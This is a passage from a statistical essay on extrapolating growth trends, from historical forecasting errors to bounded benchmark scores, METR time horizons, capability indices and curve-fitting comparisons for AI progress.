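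By then, many economists thought the upswing had begun an era of permanently higher growth. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) cites examples of this view published from 2000 to 2007, some of them after the upswing had ended. An analyst who assumed the 3% pace would continue from 2004 to 2014 would have overestimated the 2014 level of productivity by about 16%. In retrospect, the nine years of faster growth amounted to a gradual, one-time rise in productivity to about 14% above its old path.

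No test of the data up to 2004 could have shown when the upswing would end, because evidence that the pace has risen doesn't show how long it will stay high. But analysts could have allowed for another change. The pace had already changed twice since the late 1940s, once down and once up, or about once every 25 years. At that frequency, the chance of another change within any ten years is roughly one in three. A forecast that included this chance would have had a much wider range.

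### Training compute after 2012

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measured the computing power used in the largest AI training runs. This computing power grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI argued that as long as this trend continued, it was worth preparing for far more capable systems.

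The trend did not continue at that pace. A larger dataset for 2012 to 2022 gives a doubling time of about 5.7 months. Over five years, compute grows about 205,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, but only about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months. By common estimates, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, used at most about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If the 2018 trend had held, the largest training run at that time would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

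The choice of end points explains part of the error. AlexNet's developers trained it on two consumer graphics cards, and AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time. A line fitted to record-setting runs between a very low start and a very high end will be steep. Much of the increase also came from developers spending more on each run, and tiny early budgets let them move quickly from a few cards to a large cluster.

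In July 2018, two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* what would follow if experiments kept growing so fast. As a rough illustration, suppose a large run cost $10 million in 2018 and the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, as under Moore's law. To double compute every 3.4 months, developers would have to double spending every four months, and after five years a single run would cost about $360 billion. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, it would cost about $2.6 billion, which a large company can afford.

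OpenAI reported a measurement and added a conditional remark, so its failure is milder than that of the claim about Internet traffic. Its main point also held up, because compute kept growing exponentially and much faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

### Solar power and other growth that forecasters missed

Forecasters have also expected linear growth when a quantity was compounding. The best-known example comes from the *World Energy Outlook*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes every year. For many years, its main scenarios had the world adding roughly the same amount of solar capacity each year for decades to come, so total capacity would grow linearly.

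Actual additions of solar capacity rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 50 in 2015 and 140 in 2020, or by nearly a quarter each year. If additions had stayed at their 2010 level, the world would have had about 210 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2020 instead of more than 700.

Solar additions had already grown more than fiftyfold between 2000 and 2010. No plausible noise could produce that growth in a flat series, so the existing record was enough to reject constant additions. The IEA had a reason to expect a change, because solar power still depended on subsidies that governments could withdraw. Its main scenarios were also conditional, like the CDC's Ebola projection, because they assumed only the policies that governments had adopted or announced. But falling costs made new policies and new buyers likely, and the scenarios misled readers who took them as forecasts.

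Another check was the outlooks' own record, in which each one started from a higher level than the last and flattened out again. If forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the chance that five in a row are all too low is 1 in 32. The true chance is higher than that because successive outlooks cover many of the same years, so their errors are not independent. Still, a run of misses in the same direction is a good reason to question the shape of the forecast curve.

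A total can also grow slowly while one part of it grows fast. Coffman and Odlyzko describe how the telecommunications industry, which later greatly overestimated Internet growth, repeatedly underestimated demand for bandwidth in the 1990s. Data traffic was growing quickly, but it was so small beside voice calls that it hardly affected the total. In 1994, Internet traffic was about 0.05% of US long-distance voice traffic. Excluding private data lines, the total grew by about 12% in 1997, when voice grew by 8% and Internet traffic roughly doubled. At the same two rates, the total would have grown by 39% in 2001, because by then the Internet made up about a third of it. Tracking voice and Internet traffic separately would have revealed this speed-up years in advance.

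### Sorting the errors

| Error | Where it occurred | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Short window | Internet traffic, training compute | Add the next reading, or refit without the fastest stretch |
| One-off gain taken for a lasting rate | Internet traffic, productivity | Compare the pace after the gain with the pace before it, and allow for another change |
| Condition dropped from the forecast | Ebola, solar power | Ask whether people are likely to act, and restate the condition with the number |
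| Limit ignored | Internet traffic, training compute | Work out the implied use per person or the implied cost |
| Straight line kept too long | Solar power, bandwidth | Look for past errors in one direction, and separate fast-growing parts from the total |

Some of these errors were easier to avoid than others. Working out an implied cost takes minutes and needs no new data. The productivity forecasters had no such quick check, because a faster pace that ends after nine years looks the same as a lasting one until it ends.

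It is also easier to identify a limit to growth than to predict when it will matter. Between 1965 and 1970, the number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year and passed 150,000. At that rate there would have been about 200 billion by the end of 2000, so growth had to slow, but no one could tell from this calculation when it would. Projections made around 1970 assumed 25 to 30% a year, and according to Coffman and Odlyzko, growth in the 1970s appears to have matched them.

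Few people remember the modem projections, because successful forecasts attract little attention. Famous failures are a selected sample, so they can show how forecasts go wrong, but not how often, or whether forecasters overestimate growth more often than they underestimate it.

*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien et al.) reviewed 66 published modelling studies. Of 22 models that forecast case totals assuming no additional response, 18 were too high. The average percentage error grew by 29% with each additional week of forecast horizon. This error was 90% lower in models that restrained growth, for example by letting transmission decline over time or by allowing for local clusters of contacts. The 18 out of 22 is not a general error rate, because it comes from one epidemic in which a large international response made the forecasts' main assumption false. Estimating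 a general rate would require a list of forecasts compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

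## Benchmark ceilings, scales and measurement error

Unlike internet traffic, Ebola cases and solar capacity, AI capability has no countable unit, so analysts infer it from test scores. A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so how it changes over time depends on the test as well as on the models.

### What a bounded score does to steady progress

Analysts usually assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve, the logistic function

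σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)),

where *x* is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the test. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose ability rises by exactly one unit a year. As it goes from four units below the difficulty to two below, the score rises from 1.8% to 4.7% to 11.9%, multiplying by about 2.5 each year. Around the middle, it gains 23 points a year, from 27% to 50% to 73%. Two years later it creeps from 95% to 98%. The same steady progress looks exponential at first, then linear, and finally as if it had stalled.

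The early exponential growth comes from the logistic formula. When *x* is far below zero, σ(*x*) is almost equal to e^*x*, which grows by a constant percentage as *x* rises steadily. Near the top, the error rate shrinks by a constant percentage. Plotting ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) instead of the score *p* removes both distortions, so steady progress appears as a straight line.

This correction works only if the curve's floor and ceiling are where the analyst thinks they are. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, and mistakes in the answer key keep even a perfect model below 100%. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong and the analyst doesn't know it, models that are really 3, 4, 5 and 6 units above the difficulty will appear to be 2.6, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.8 units above it. The measured gain per step falls from 0.6 to 0.2, even though the true gain is 1 unit each time.

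### Precision near the ceiling

Even when the ceiling is exactly 100%, scores close to it contain little information. With *n* independent questions, the standard error of a score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). One unit of ability moves the score by about α*p*(1 − *p*), where α is the slope of the S-curve. Dividing the first by the second gives the standard error of the estimated ability:

1/(α√(*np*(1 − *p*))).

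For 200 questions and a slope of 1, this gives:

| Score | Standard error of ability, in units | Questions needed to match the precision at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 200 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 556 |
| 95% | 0.32 | 1,053 |
| 99% | 0.71 | 5,051 |

The errors at 10%, 5% and 1% are the same as those at 90%, 95% and 99%, so a test that is far too hard is as uninformative as one that is far too easy. At 99%, the estimate depends on about two wrong answers. A model at that level has a 13% chance of answering all 200 questions correctly, and a perfect score puts no upper limit on ability.

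The time needed to detect a change of pace grows with the noise to the power of two thirds. If measurement error were the only noise, detection would take 2.9 times as long with tests on which models score 99% as with tests on which they score 50%.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

Switching to harder tests as models improve keeps scores in the informative range, but then the analyst has to put old and new tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues do this with a single equation for the score of a model on a benchmark:

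score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. When the slope is steep, scores climb from low to high over a narrow range of capability.

Models that have taken both tests link the two scales. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Model A scores 73% on it, which gives *C* = 1, and model B scores 88%, which gives *C* = 2. On a harder benchmark, A scores 27% and B scores 50%. B's 50% puts the harder benchmark's difficulty at 2, and A's 27% then gives it a slope of 1. A later model scores 98% on the easy benchmark, where a small error in the score greatly changes the estimate of *C*. It scores 88% on the harder one, which places it at *C* = 4 with much more confidence.

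Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps poorly measured quantities from becoming extreme. The method rightly gives results near a ceiling little influence, because a small error in score there corresponds to a large error in capability. At a slope of 1, a difference of two percentage points corresponds to 0.08 units of capability between 49% and 51%, but to 1.1 units between 97% and 99%.

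The scores don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves *C* − *D* unchanged, and halving them all while doubling every slope leaves α(*C* − *D*) unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore choose a reference benchmark, a test of everyday reasoning called WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 on that scale and 126 on the public ECI, which uses a different convention, so percentage growth in such an index is meaningless.

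Describing each model's ability with one number is also a simplification. The equation predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. If developers focus more on the kinds of task that make up most of the index, the index will rise faster than their models' general ability.

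Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. A model that suddenly does well on one may be rated too highly until more results arrive.

### One record on three scales

To give the index a more familiar meaning, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest:

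time horizon ≈ exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), in minutes.

The correlation was high, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 (METR's estimate is about 4), 108 for o3 (about 110) and 181 for GPT-5 (about 137).

Because *C* is in the exponent, linear growth in the index means exponential growth in the time horizon, measured in hours. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, the formula gives a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year and doubles every four months, or every three and a half to five months across the interval. The next table shows four years of growth at this pace. Its last column gives the score on a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.10 and slope 4.

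| Year | Index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 25 seconds | 1% |
| 1 | 1.55 | 3 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 24 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 90% |
| 4 | 3.20 | 23 hours | 99% |

All three columns describe the same models, so "Is AI progress linear or exponential?" has no answer until someone names the scale.

### The dispute over the vertical axis

Some critics argue that none of these scales is the right one, because intellectual ability has no natural unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on its scale. A test score ranks people or models, but a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 4.

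A reader's reply to *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the time-horizon graph, shows how much the choice of scale affects how large a gain looks. On METR's tasks, o3 succeeded about 66% of the time, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%, a gain of nine points in a year of enormous investment. Opus 4.5's time horizon, however, was roughly twice that of GPT-5 and three times that of o3.

The capability index has the same problem. Benchmark scores can establish the order of the models, but the distances between them depend partly on the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity. An analyst could stretch the top half of the scale and reshape every S-curve to match. The predicted scores would be exactly the same, but the straight line would bend upwards.

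Hours have a true zero, and "twice as long" has a plain meaning, but capability is probably not proportional to hours. METR estimated a time horizon of about 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier progress in computing, which seems implausible.

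The exponential growth in hours may also arise because a somewhat harder task often takes a person several times as long. A METR employee, replying to the same critique in a personal capacity, said the trend is exponential mainly because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time and models' raw scores on them improve at a roughly constant rate. Fitting other curves instead of the logistic one gave the same trend.

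Even on a logarithmic scale of hours, equal steps are not equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their method predicted success on held-out tasks better than their baseline method on all twelve measures, mainly because it did better for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

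Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons on a logarithmic axis. METR's graph may therefore be a better guide to ability on this scale than to the length of task a model can do. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

Some comparisons hold whatever scale the vertical axis uses. Suppose a graph shows *f*(*C*), where *C* is capability on an unknown true scale and *f* is any smooth, increasing function. The slope of the graph is *f*′(*C*) × d*C*/d*t*. Capability is practically the same just before and just after a given date, so *f*′(*C*) cancels when an analyst divides the slope just after that date by the slope just before it. If the pace suddenly doubles on one scale, it therefore doubles on every scale. A jump also remains a jump, though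 its size changes. Lags stay the same, so a developer that reaches a level five months after another is five months behind on every scale.

A suitable rescaling *f* can straighten a gradual bend or turn a straight line into one. Anyone claiming that progress is compounding therefore has to name the scale, which isn't necessary for a claim that the pace suddenly doubled. The natural choice is a scale on which the earlier record was straight, such as the index or the logarithm of hours, but the analyst still has to assume that equal steps on that scale represent equal progress at levels no earlier model had reached.

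The argument also requires the test to stay the same. METR's suite combines a set of tasks that take people under a minute with sets of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress will produce a kink in the trend where the frontier moves from one set to the next. Similarly, many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models, and may have exaggerated those models' lead in the index. Progress on both measures sped up in 2024, but both could have this distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than agreement between two independent measures would be.

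### Noise in the measurements

In 2025, the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks. With 14 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but never succeeded on the six tasks of two to four hours, and the fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. Most of those six tasks came from cybersecurity contests, and the critique suggests that Anthropic had been careful about training on such material. That caution may have lowered the model's estimated horizon.

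In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times.

Like autocorrelated readings, repeated attempts at the same task provide less information than the same number of independent ones, because a model tends to succeed every time or fail every time. METR makes six attempts per task. Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts by a model at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

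The human times also add error. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis found the doubling time robust, calculates that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts as well as successes raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does such work every day.

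The test setup varies between models. After trial runs, METR chooses and adjusts each model's scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Reviewers then check suspicious successes for cheating and may change the result. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its estimates. The setup is less controlled for the capability index, because Ho and colleagues took many scores from outside sources that had tested different models in different ways.

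Developers can also tune models to the tests, sometimes without meaning to. METR has published short descriptions of many of its tasks, and a large share of those in the one-to-four-hour range involve cybersecurity or machine learning, fields that developers work on anyway. High scores may therefore exaggerate what a model can do elsewhere. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee. Tuning distorts the measured pace of progress only if the amount of tuning changes over time.

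Release dates are irregular, and they record when a company chose to publish a model rather than when the model reached a given ability. If an index rises by 15 points a year, holding a finished model back for three months puts its score almost 4 points below the trend, about twice the noise assumed in the earlier worked example. Some models are also missing. METR's list, last updated in May 2026, has no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

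### The frontier record keeps lucky scores

Ho and colleagues measure how fast the best models are improving with the frontier record, which includes a model only if it beat every earlier one on release. A model can enter because it is better or because measurement error raised its score, while an equally able model with an unlucky score is left out, so scores in the record overstate ability on average.

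Suppose several models have the same true ability and their scores scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will exceed the true ability by an average of 1.1 points with two models, 2.3 with five and 3.1 with ten. Roughly equal ability is a realistic assumption, since Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. If the number of competitors stays the same, this excess raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. If the number grows from two to ten over two years, the best score rises by an extra point a year, even though the models' true ability is improving no faster.

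A single lucky score distorts short-term readings of the trend. If scores are rising by 15 points a year, ordinary successors will take about three months to beat a record that is 4 points too high. The graph then shows a jump followed by a pause, and an analyst may try to explain both. Retesting the record holder on fresh tasks largely removes the problem, because the luck is unlikely to repeat. Fitting the trend to all models near the frontier also largely removes it.

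### METR's ceiling

By early 2026, the best models were close to the top of METR's suite. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) wrote that its intervals had usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction and were now widening. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

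In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph with a time horizon of 16 hours or more and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned on the graph that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about 19 months of progress at the old rate. The upper end is especially uncertain because METR needs tasks that the model usually fails in order to locate the point where it succeeds half the time. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, well below the upper limit of 55 hours.

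Another suite had the same problem a few months later. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how long a task GPT-6 Astra can manage without first writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the estimate was rough, between 8 minutes and an hour and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end exceeds the 7 minutes the same group had forecast for 2028, so a saturated test can still show that a model is ahead of a forecast, though not by how much.

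In METR's latest statement on measuring newer models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report fast progress on work relevant to AI research and say that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR estimates GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

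The longer tasks raise the ceiling, but most of their human times are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test. These tasks also extend the scale into a range where nobody has established how human time relates to difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that this relation might become unusually flat or steep for longer tasks, and that the standard fit would not reveal it. The flat stretch they found, from 2 to 30 minutes, covers almost four doublings. If there is another between a day and a week, models could cross it with little improvement, and the horizon would appear to accelerate.

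Switching to a new benchmark suite can also shift the level of measured scores. If the size of that shift is unknown, it can take up to 59% longer to tell exponential from linear growth. Running enough older models on the new tasks would provide an estimate of the shift and avoid most of the delay.

Open-ended tasks are harder still to turn into a trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was nevertheless "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. These grades rank the models and show improvement, but the distances between grades aren't fixed, so an analyst can't use them to calculate how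 fast models are improving.

Results on everyday work suggest that models can reliably complete only much shorter tasks there than METR's graph implies. Faisal cites estimates by the writer Ramez Naam, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while figures extrapolated from METR's graph are 41 and 33 times as high. If these ratios stayed constant over time, the doubling time would be the same for everyday work as for METR's tasks. Testing this would require measuring everyday work repeatedly over several years, with the same tasks and the same standard of success.

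## Which curve fits the AI data

Analysts have fitted straight lines, exponentials, hyperbolas and S-curves to measurements of AI progress, and most of these curves look convincing on a graph. Comparing them fairly requires scoring them all the same way, and several disputes about the AI data are about how to score the curves.

### How to score a curve

The likelihood of a curve is the probability it assigns to the observed data. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors has the highest likelihood.

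Likelihood alone favours flexible curves. A parabola never fits worse than a straight line, because a straight line is a parabola with no bend. Analysts therefore add a penalty for each fitted number. The penalty is 2 under the Akaike criterion, which was used in the sea-level dispute, and the natural logarithm of the number of readings under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). With 15 readings, about the length of METR's frontier record in late 2025, a parabola has to reduce the squared errors by about 12% to score better than a straight line under the Akaike criterion, and by about 17% under BIC. If the true trend is straight, noise alone will produce a large enough reduction about one time in five under the Akaike criterion and one time in seven under BIC.

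Another method is to hold back some of the data, fit the curve to the rest, and score its predictions for the missing part. In March, METR (2026) used this to compare ways of calculating a time horizon. It held back a whole family of similar tasks at a time, because a missing task would have been too easy to predict if similar ones had stayed in the data. METR's standard method fits a separate curve to each AI model and lets the steepness vary between models. A version with the same steepness for every model predicted the missing tasks better, so letting the steepness vary added more error from noise than it removed.

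To test forecasts, the analyst has to hold back the latest readings. Almost any smooth curve can predict a missing reading in the middle of the record, because that only requires filling the gap between the readings on either side.

Comparing curves also requires measuring their errors on the same scale. In 2025, one analyst found that a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted METR's horizons much better than an exponential, with a total squared error of 0.21 compared with 1.29. But the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms. A fit to logarithms gives a horizon of a few seconds as much weight as one of two hours, so it tends to miss the long horizons by more. When a second analyst fitted both curves to the horizons, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. With both fitted to logarithms,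 the exponential was better by a wider margin. The first analyst accepted the correction.

METR also found that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or linear growth in hours. The second analyst found that an exponential whose growth rate rises exponentially was almost indistinguishable from the ordinary one over the same data, and that an S-curve looked equally good. The accelerating curve implies much faster growth and the S-curve much slower growth, so the exponential's good fit doesn't settle what comes next.

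### Why equally good fits give different forecasts

Suppose progress follows a parabola and an analyst fits a straight line to *T* years of it. The line is off by *cT*²/12 at the end of the record, by the earlier formula for the leftover bend. The error is 5.5 times as large *T*/2 years after the record ends, and 13 times as large after *T* years.

Suppose a line through three years of time horizons on a logarithmic scale is off by 0.3 doublings at the end of the data. That is a 23% error in hours, far less than the uncertainty of a single horizon. Three years later, the line is off by 3.9 doublings, or 17 months of progress at one doubling every 4.3 months.

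*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 Bayesian reanalysis, shows the same effect in the real data. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits the trend. The reanalysis estimates model abilities, task difficulty and the trend together, and allows tasks that take people equally long to differ in difficulty.

The author tried four curves for ability over time. One of them, a straight line, corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon measured in hours. The table gives the average estimates of when the 50% time horizon will reach one month and 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year threshold with automated coding.

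| Curve for ability | Fitted numbers | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Parabola | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power of time | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| S-curve | 4 | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The straight line and the parabola differ by 10 months on the first date and by 31 months on the second. The intervals understate the true uncertainty because the reanalysis treats the human completion times as exact.

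Each curve's score is the sum of the log probabilities it gives to results left out of the fit. The four scores lie within about 6 points, which the author treats as a tie. That seems right. A 6-point lead would mean odds of 400 to 1 in a simple comparison with independent data, but results from related models on similar tasks are not independent, and the score tests how well a curve fills gaps rather than how well it forecasts.

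When the data can't distinguish between curves, the result depends on the analyst's starting assumptions. Another fit used a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and its estimate of that date hardly moved from the range assumed at the start. The data did rule out a downward bend in the power curve, which can bend either way, but they did not rule out an S-curve, which can stay nearly straight for years before it flattens.

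### Does a longer record help?

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, but the reanalysis used only results from METR's newer task suite, which start in 2023. He expected most of the alternatives to fit the early years badly, and guessed that a straight line or a power curve with a slight upward bend would fit best over the whole period.

The author then refitted the four curves to the old and new results together, but the gap between the best and worst scores shrank to about 3 points instead of widening. The longer record has a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 that no single smooth curve follows well, so all four curves had the same fault. The author did not try a broken line, so we don't know from this refit how well one would have done.

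METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times that point to the same kink:

| Models released since | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | – |
| 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | – |

Under steady exponential growth, these figures would differ only by chance, but the choice of tasks also affects them. On the older task suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Faisal reported METR's latest estimate as 3.6 months, or about 110 days, based on a suite with still longer tasks. This is between the figures for 2023 and 2024, so it gives no clear sign that the pace has kept rising, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

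The reanalysis also argued that METR's horizons for 80% success are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the very hard ones pull down the average success rate. Kwa replied that METR's method already reflects much of this variation. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's rather than a tenth as long. In the reanalysis, allowing for the variation delays the crossing dates by 10 to 20 months but doesn't make the choice of curve any clearer.

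### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared curves by how well they forecast. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the WeirdML index of coding tasks. To each it fitted eight curves:

- one straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line that may break once, if BIC favours a break
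- five smooth curves that bend upward, from a very gentle bend to a hyperbola

For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the end of the data. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. A longer horizon would have been a harder test, but the record was too short to provide many examples.

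Results like these can depend on which models enter the record, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

| Version | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Frontier record | Each model that beat all earlier ones on release |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Daily best | The highest score so far, repeated every day until a model beats it |
| Daily interpolated | Daily values along straight lines between one record score and the next |

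Choosing models by name avoids the frontier record's bias towards lucky scores, because models are included regardless of their scores. If developers release smaller improvements more often, a method that gives every release equal weight can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. The daily versions avoid this by interpolating between records, although their hundreds of values contain no more information than the few scores behind them.

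All four versions led to the same broad conclusions. Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Across the other three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. These lines show both a jump and progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models.

Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, because small changes to the data could change which curve fit best. It repeated the comparison after leaving out single models, or a tenth of the daily values at a time. A curve counted as one of the best if it fit better than the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. On each individual measure, several upward-bending curves qualified. Two straight lines joined at a kink and a smooth curve can give similar predictions for the next six months but very different ones for the next five years.

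The better forecasts from separate lines are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the period from June 2024 to April 2026 fits only three six-month forecasts that don't overlap, so the many refits reuse much of the same data. The split also benefits from hindsight. In June 2024, before the first reasoning model, nobody could have known where to start a second line. Ho and colleagues ran a more realistic test by extending the trend from September 2024, and their forecast was slightly too low. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

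Epoch AI also required all five smooth curves to bend upward, so a slowdown could have appeared only as a shallower line after a break. The study therefore provides good evidence that progress sped up but little evidence about whether it will level off. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

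### The claim that progress has passed its midpoint

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the strongest case for levelling off. It fits an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth is fastest, is 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth is already slowing.

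Ge and colleagues' S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But this comparison has the same flaw as the one between the hyperbola and the exponential, because METR fitted its curve to logarithms and Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to minutes. When errors are measured in minutes, a curve can miss GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds by a factor of a thousand with almost no effect on its mean squared error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they scored every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

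They also suggest why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their second model, a time horizon is the product of the base model's ability and the boost from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They estimate the midpoints at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. As gains from one technology level off, gains from the next keep the time horizon growing, until no new technology arrives. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

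Ge and colleagues say that the plateau follows from their assumptions, because a product of S-curves has to level off without another breakthrough. Their mathematical proof uses a simplified version of the model in which the percentage growth rate can only fall, so it can't reproduce the speed-up since 2024. The version they fitted to the data does reproduce it, because in that version reasoning can multiply an existing ability by a growing factor.

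Later measurements provide a fairer test. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint height. If the midpoint was in June 2025, the ceiling would be roughly 200 minutes, because the measured horizons on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4. METR estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks and added the result to its graph in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. That result alone was not decisive, because its 95% interval extended down to 110 minutes.

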